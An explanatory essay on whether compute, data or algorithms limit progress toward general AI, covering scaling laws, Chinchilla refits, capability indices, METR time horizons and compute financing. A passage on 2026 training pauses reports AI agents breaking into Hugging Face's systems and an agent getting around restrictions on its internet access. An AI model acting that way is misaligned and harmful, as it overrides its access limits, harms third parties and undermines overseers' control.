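# Compute, data and algorithms as limits on progress toward general AI, and whether one scaling law covers them

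## What scaling laws say and when an input is the limit

General AI, or artificial general intelligence, means a computer system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Most current attempts to build one start from large language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting text. Building such a model takes computing power, data, and algorithms for learning from the data. People who think that progress toward general AI is slowing or soon will slow usually blame too little computing power, too little text left to learn from, or algorithms that use both inefficiently. Experiments can address part of this dispute. Researchers have trained language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the results.

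### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that comes next gets a higher probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens of text outside its training data. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and a loss of 1.94 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent.

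The model's size, N, is its number of parameters. U is the number of unique tokens in the available data, and T is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. U and T are equal when training passes over the data once.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For each token, the forward pass uses each of the model's N parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, or about 2N operations in total. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about 4N more. Training on T tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6NT operations.

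In a power law, a quantity changes by the same factor each time its input doubles. If a term has the form A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters and α = 0.34, every doubling of N multiplies the term by 0.79, whether N goes from one million to two million or from one billion to two billion. Each doubling therefore reduces the term by a smaller amount than the one before, and requires twice as many new parameters.

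### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) established these trends for large language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law in each of model size, data and compute "when not bottlenecked by the other two". Doubling the parameters cut the loss by 5%. Returns diminished when only model size or only data grew, and a model eight times as large needed about five times the data to avoid this penalty.

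They also found that, as the compute budget C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best data size as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore build a model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times the text. Developers did roughly that. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

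Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, took up the same question with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and answered it in three ways. First they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which reached the lowest loss at each level of compute. Next they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each; too small and too large a model both did worse, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size. Last, they fitted one formula to all the runs:

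L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β

L is the loss. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal model because the next word of a text is rarely certain. The size term A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters. The data term B/U^β is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Hoffmann and colleagues write D for the token count; their runs used the data about once, so U and T are about equal. The part of the loss above E is the reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues had no E in their formula, so their exponents describe the whole loss and are much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues reported in 2022.

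With C fixed, more parameters mean fewer tokens, and the formula gives the best split between them. The loss is lowest where a one per cent increase in model size would reduce it by as much as a one per cent increase in data, that is, where αA/N^α = βB/U^β. Together with C = 6NU, this makes the best model size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best data size proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β were equal, both exponents would be one half. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, and 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54 for data. With a hundred times the compute, the best model is therefore about ten times as large and trained on about ten times as much text.

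Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and was trained on more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter). On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. They acknowledged that this was one comparison at large scale.

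Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 to the learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training steps shrink over a run), which Kaplan and colleagues had kept the same for short and long runs. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the gap mainly to small models and to a parameter count that left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers.

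*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models are very sensitive to their training settings. When the researchers tried four settings per model size, no scaling law was visible, and they got an accurate one only when they tried 256. A scaling law therefore describes well-tuned runs, and a badly tuned experiment can produce a wrong exponent. A wrong exponent from 2020 led developers to build models too large for their data.

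### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies them to Chinchilla, three enlarged versions of it, and Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
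| Twice the data | 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.083 | 0.134 | 1.908 |
| Twice the parameters | 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.066 | 0.163 | 1.919 |
| Twice both | 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 0.066 | 0.134 | 1.890 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |

Doubling Chinchilla's training data would lower its loss by about 0.029, and doubling its parameters would lower it by about 0.018. Either change doubles the training compute, so for the same compute, adding data lowers loss about 1.6 times as much as adding parameters.

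These savings look tiny partly because no amount of scaling can remove 1.69 of the 1.937. The reducible loss also falls slowly. If a developer always splits the budget optimally, it falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which with these constants is about C^(−0.15). Ten times the compute then removes about 30 per cent of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute.

### What makes an input the binding limit

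The binding limit is the input whose increase would lower the loss most for the resources it takes. In the example, if compute is the only resource counted, that input is text. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same measure, performance gained per unit of the constrained resource, to compare methods of saving data, memory and compute.

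The formula adds a term for limited model size to a term for limited training text, so increasing either input lowers the loss, not only increasing the scarcer one. For Chinchilla, these terms are 0.083 and 0.163. Whether compute or data is the limit is therefore a question of degree, and the degree shifts as a developer spends more. Each doubling of the text shrinks the data term, so the next doubling lowers the loss by less.

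Compute has no term of its own in the formula, but it caps the product of N and T. A developer short of compute therefore has to accept a size term and a data term that are both higher than they would be with more compute. A developer short of text can still shrink the size term by training a larger model. Researchers call training data-constrained when unique data is fixed but compute can grow. By the same constants, about 3.5 times the parameters would lower Chinchilla's loss as much as twice the data, and matching four times the data would take about 18 times the parameters. No increase in size could match sixteen times the data, which would lower the loss by 0.088, because the whole size term is only 0.083. The larger of these figures require extrapolating well beyond the runs used to fit the formula. They probably also overstate how much size can help, because real networks that are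 very large for their data overfit, meaning they fit the training examples in ways that make predictions on new text worse.

Text is in short supply only if the data term is large and new text either is unavailable or costs more than it is worth. A large data term alone can also mean that developers divided their compute badly between parameters and data, as Gopher's did. Doubling Gopher's data would have lowered its loss by 0.044, four times the 0.011 from doubling its parameters. More text was available, since Chinchilla was later trained on more.

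### The disputed constants

The published constants were wrong in ways that affect the example. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula to 240 data points read off a graph in the 2022 paper. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by around 13 per cent for a typical dataset, and that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. Error margins as narrow as those in the 2022 paper would have needed about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had fewer than 500.

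The new fit has E = 1.82, and at Chinchilla's size and data it makes the size and data terms nearly equal, at about 0.081 and 0.075. It therefore doesn't support the earlier conclusion that text was Chinchilla's binding limit. The higher E also means that increasing scale can reduce the loss by less. The correction also affects other work that used the old values. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, the web page that accompanies the replication, lists several examples, including a popular blog post that used those values to argue that developers might be "running out of data".

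The advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the constants in the 2022 formula. With its original constants, the formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with their other two methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15 per cent, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the method of fixed compute budgets, with an estimated effect of 6.5 per cent of training compute on data from Meta's Llama 3.

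The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter minimises the training loss for a given training budget. This ratio does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more text per parameter. A high ratio of tokens to parameters therefore does not show that a developer lacks the compute for a larger model.

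### Where algorithms come in

The formula has no separate term for the quality of the learning algorithm, whose effect is included in the constants. Bryant and Liu, whose own law in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) has more terms, point out that the fitted numbers change with the type of network, the mix of data and the training recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that both of their exponents were below one half and urged that future models and training methods raise them.

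The effect could be large. If a better method raised β from 0.28 to 0.30 and left the other constants alone, Chinchilla's data term would drop from 0.163 to about 0.093, the same reduction as training on seven times as much text. This is only an illustration, since nobody can change one constant without affecting the others.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer what they describe as the first theory to predict these exponents for modern language models, though only where data is the limit. They derive the data exponent from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their predictions matched small models trained on two text collections. If the result extends to large models, the data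 exponent depends partly on language itself, which may limit how much better algorithms can raise it.

With the formula in hand, the three rival claims are easier to tell apart.

- **Compute:** chips, electricity or money will stop growing fast enough for model size and training data to keep rising together.
- **Data:** the supply of good unique text is falling behind compute, so that the data term stays high whatever developers spend; "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck", as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) write in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*.
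- **Algorithms:** present methods learn too little from each token and each operation, and better ones would lower the loss with compute and text unchanged.

The 2022 formula is not enough on its own, partly because it counts repeated tokens as if they were new. Researchers needed separate laws for repeated data.

### Loss is not capability

Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, while debates about general AI are about what a system can do. The two are related. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.057 below Gopher's, and it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU, though it did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects.

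Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on whether the loss of small models predicts the task scores of larger ones. The scores followed a simple linear trend in 39 per cent of cases. In the others, they could jump suddenly or fall with scale, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. This is partly because the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models with the same loss can perform differently on tasks, and proposes weighting tokens by their importance to the skill being measured.

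The link between loss and capability is tighter if the training data stays the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities across changes of size, architecture and training settings, provided that they learned from the same data. Developers who respond to a shortage of text by filtering it, or by adding new kinds of it, change the data, and after such a change loss and capability need not improve together. The formula also covers only pretraining, the first and general stage of training. It has no term for what the model gains from later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward scores the attempts.

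## Has progress toward general AI slowed?

By most published measures, AI systems have improved faster since 2024 than before. These measures come mainly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to all intellectual work. People who say that progress has slowed are often talking about something other than capability, and they can be right even while capability keeps rising.

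Some people who say progress has slowed mean that each additional unit of pretraining compute now brings a smaller improvement than it used to. Others mean that developers are increasing their compute more slowly, or that scores on tests of ability are rising more slowly. Others accept that progress has been fast so far but predict that it will slow. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the rest. For example, a developer that gets less from each operation can still improve its models quickly by buying many more operations.

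The scaling laws also predict smaller gains. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so each improvement is smaller than the last, even for a developer whose models follow the law exactly. A claim that pretraining has stalled therefore needs evidence that the loss is falling more slowly than the law predicts.

That requires figures for the largest models, which companies mostly keep private. According to TheZvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record in November 2026 of how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it falls when the loss falls. Such a record can show whether pretraining is still improving, but calculating the gain per unit of compute also requires knowing how much compute each model took and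 how much of the improvement came from better algorithms or data.

### The plateau claims of 2024

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he said at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that data had peaked, since there is only one internet.

Press reports also suggested that progress had slowed. The Information reported that Orion, a model OpenAI was developing, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. According to an OpenAI employee, Orion might not beat earlier models at programming. Reuters cited three unnamed people who described delays and disappointing results at several large laboratories. These were second-hand accounts of unreleased models. Sutskever also stood to gain if scale mattered less, because his new company,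 Safe Superintelligence, had much less money than its competitors.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It had already released o1, one of the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, and developers train it largely through reinforcement learning. Reasoning models soon overtook models that relied mainly on pretraining, so capability kept rising even if the plateau that Sutskever described was real.

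### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to those two.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model | Score | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
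| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Yes | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

On a capability index, GPT-4.5 scored 11 points more than GPT-4 but five fewer than o1, which came out ten weeks earlier. GPT-5 then scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5, although outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used less compute to train it. The index can therefore rise quickly even if the returns to pretraining are falling, because developers also improve models through later training and by letting them compute for longer when they answer.

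Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models since September 2024. Among other models, the best score rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was about two points above that trend, so the index shows no plateau even for non-reasoning models. However, the index measures improvement per year, so a steady rise could hide growing spending on compute.

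In an earlier analysis that did not separate the two kinds of model, Epoch AI found that scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The data go back to December 2021, and the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. For example, Epoch AI gives a range of 90 to 116 for Chinchilla.

Since September 2024, progress has been faster than before, but its pace has stayed nearly constant. Short lulls are normal. For example, the record o1 set in December 2024 lasted more than three months. Claude Fable 5 still held the record when Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September 2026, twelve weeks after the model's release and just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

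Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the change of pace is real. The researchers took four measures of capability and tried eight kinds of curve on each, from a straight line to a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions against later results, then added another observation and repeated. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

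The fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of work, but also notes that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained models in these subjects, where correct answers are easy to reward because they can be checked automatically.

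The scale of Epoch AI's mathematics index also makes rates of progress hard to interpret. Epoch AI models the probability that a system answers a question correctly as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. This is a reasonable way to rank systems, but whether ten points represent the same improvement at 130 as at 150 depends on the formula's assumptions. Progress that is "twice as fast" in index points may therefore not be twice as fast in usefulness.

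### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the 50 per cent time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. The tasks mostly involve software.

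In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the full series. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on that update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold a year (doubling every 7.6 months) before 2024. Epoch AI dated the change to October 2024 and found an acceleration of only 40 per cent. Both analyses found a speed-up, but its size depends heavily on the models and dates an analyst includes.

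By early 2026 the best models could complete nearly all of METR's tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. In January she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and she now thought her forecasts for software were much too low. But the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were long enough to test it properly.

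The estimates had also become sensitive to the statistical methods used. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent and older models' by less. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, so results near that limit cannot show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

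Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For the models, tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons probably overstates the gain in ability. This does not explain the later growth from five hours to twelve, because difficulty rises with length again in that range.

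METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results for public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the concern that the measured speed-up is mainly in work a computer can check.

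### Evidence from inside the companies

Tests of public models do not cover systems that companies have not released. METR examined Anthropic's internal models in a study published on 5 November 2026. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

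This result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. TheZvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue for a single jump at the model called Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Outsiders also cannot fully check the study. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and METR depends on the company for access.

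In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their result is compatible with METR's finding about training compute if the extra money went into experiments or staff, but it leaves less of the acceleration for AI assistance to explain.

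Naam's main objection is that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real work. Using data from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside the companies, he estimated that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Capabilities Index and METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

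The same company's figures look better at lower reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. So the length of task they could complete about one time in four at least doubled in seven months. Results ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

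Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark horizons as a measure of real work, but it is weaker evidence of a slowdown. Progress that falls short of a forecast may still be as fast as it was the year before, and the company data cover too few months to establish that the trend has changed.

### Forecasts and deliberate pauses

Several people expect progress to slow later. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onward. Others expect the slowdown after 2028, when further growth in compute may become too expensive. METR's November results show continued exponential growth, but this does not refute the earliest of these forecasts, because growth can remain exponential at a lower rate.

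In 2026 companies also delayed their own work for safety reasons. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it announced a wider pause in training its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

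The pauses did not stop releases for long. By late November OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra 6.2, according to TheZvi. A longer pause could make capability level off even if developers had enough compute and data and their algorithms kept improving, and no scaling law accounts for a decision to stop training.

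## The case that compute is the limit

People who think compute is the limit argue that steady progress needs exponential growth in compute, because each further cut in the loss takes a large multiple of the compute already used. They say this growth can't last because developers will eventually run short of money, electricity, chips or time to build. They disagree mainly about when that will happen.

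### What ten times the compute buys

Under the 2022 formula, the reducible loss falls as about C^(−0.154), where C is compute, if compute is always split between parameters and text in the best way. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30 per cent (10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70). Halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)). The table starts from Chinchilla's compute and assumes the best split throughout.

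| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.240 | 1.930 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.169 | 1.859 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.118 | 1.808 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 0.083 | 1.773 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.07, the second by 0.05 and the third by less than 0.04. The bottom row is close to the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The loss figures extrapolate far beyond the runs that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, and later researchers corrected the constants, so the pattern of shrinking gains is more reliable than the exact values.

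### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord gives a starker version of this arithmetic in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Under the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, the loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. The compute required therefore grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as about the 11th, and the number of parameters as about the 13th. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow that steeply.

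Ord's factor of a million isn't comparable with the factor of 90 above, because the 2020 law has no irreducible loss and his figure is for halving the whole loss. Under the 2022 formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, because 1.69 of it is irreducible. Ord concludes from the bend in the 2022 paper's curve on logarithmic axes that returns diminish even faster than a power law. But any curve that falls towards a floor above zero bends this way, so some of the bend reflects the unpredictability of text rather than a fault in the models.

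He also points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. In most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach each level of quality, but in his view they have not changed how steeply that requirement rises from one level to the next.

Ord argues that progress has been impressive over time but poor relative to the resources used, and that developers had plenty of room to increase spending. He doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake. A model's value could also rise much faster than its accuracy. If a slightly more accurate model can do a job its predecessor could not, a small fall in loss may justify a very large expense.

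This reply is plausible because the loss averages over all tokens, so a large gain in one skill can barely change it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and a better model raises its probability for those tokens from 10 to 90 per cent. The model has nearly mastered the skill, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.002. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov's 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly explains why returns continue at all. Text describes a huge number of rare things, some of which come up only once in a hundred billion tokens, and a model that has learned the more common ones goes on to learn rarer ones.

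So the loss is a poor measure of how much a tenfold increase in compute improves a model's abilities. But even if each increase brings a large gain, a developer still needs ten times as much compute for the next gain.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives most of the current growth rates in the next table. The figure for the largest data centre comes from Epoch AI's survey of individual sites, and the figure for the length of training runs comes from its analysis of training times.

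| Quantity | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4× |

Compute grows fivefold a year, or tenfold in about 17 months. Most of this growth comes from spending, which rises 3.5-fold a year, while chips improve 1.49-fold. Together these give a factor of 5.2, close to the observed rate. If spending stopped rising and only the chips improved, a tenfold increase in compute, which by the formula cuts reducible loss by 30 per cent, would take nearly six years.

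The fivefold rate is the trend since 2020, and Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. Longer training runs have also contributed to this growth, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers will reach that length around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing capacity equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects no site to exceed Colossus 2 by much until the second half of 2027, when it expects growth to return to the trend as Meta's Hyperion and another very large site open. Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. A company can use part of a site for a training run or link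 several sites.

Spending on compute is already very large. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly as much as a million American homes use, costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI also found that these companies' investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations before the end of the year.

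Leading developers have so far grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

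It still forecasts progress after that point. Even if investment stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could train new models with the compute they had.

### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI also argues that the time between planning a model and releasing it gets longer as AI projects grow, because each new scale requires something that takes longer to build.

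| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

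Epoch AI argues that investors are unwilling to pay for a thousandfold expansion in compute all at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next. Longer lead times therefore mean longer waits between decisions and slower growth in compute.

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing by about 2.2 times a year. At that rate a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. The estimate is rough, and elsewhere in the same essay the figure is eight months per tenfold increase, with four months as a plausible alternative. The argument applies to a company's total compute, so a company can keep increasing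 the size of its training runs for a year or two by giving them a larger share of that total.

The estimated construction times still look fairly accurate. Epoch AI now finds that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Some projects have been much quicker. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days.

The assumption that investors will wait has held up less well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. The original projection used a 2.2-fold rate. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders committed nearly $50 billion to equipment and data centres for Anthropic, which had announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Five data-centre projects went ahead in parallel, and the lenders relied on Anthropic's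 promise of future payments instead of waiting for the finished products to earn money.

The lenders did want protection, and Google and the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on most of the debt if the payments stopped. Lenders also supplied $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, but at 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on the largest guaranteed portion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. However, this evidence concerns tens of billions of dollars, while Nesov's argument is about hundreds of billions.

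### Nesov's argument about the years after 2028

Nesov compares the roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022 with the system planned for its site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The new system would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips and about 160 times the computing power. Computing power would therefore grow by a factor of 3.55 a year. Chips that deliver more computing per dollar account for a factor of about 1.4, and developers have to spend more to get the rest.

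He estimates that the Abilene system would cost $22–28 billion. At the same rate of growth, a leading system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he calls "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030. He thinks nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, spending levels off and compute grows only as fast as chips improve.

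On Nesov's figures, compute grows about 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028. If it then grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years, until about 2050. By the 2022 formula, each increase removes nearly 70 per cent of the reducible loss. Nesov adds that developers will run out of natural text at about the time growth slows, which would make the second increase less useful.

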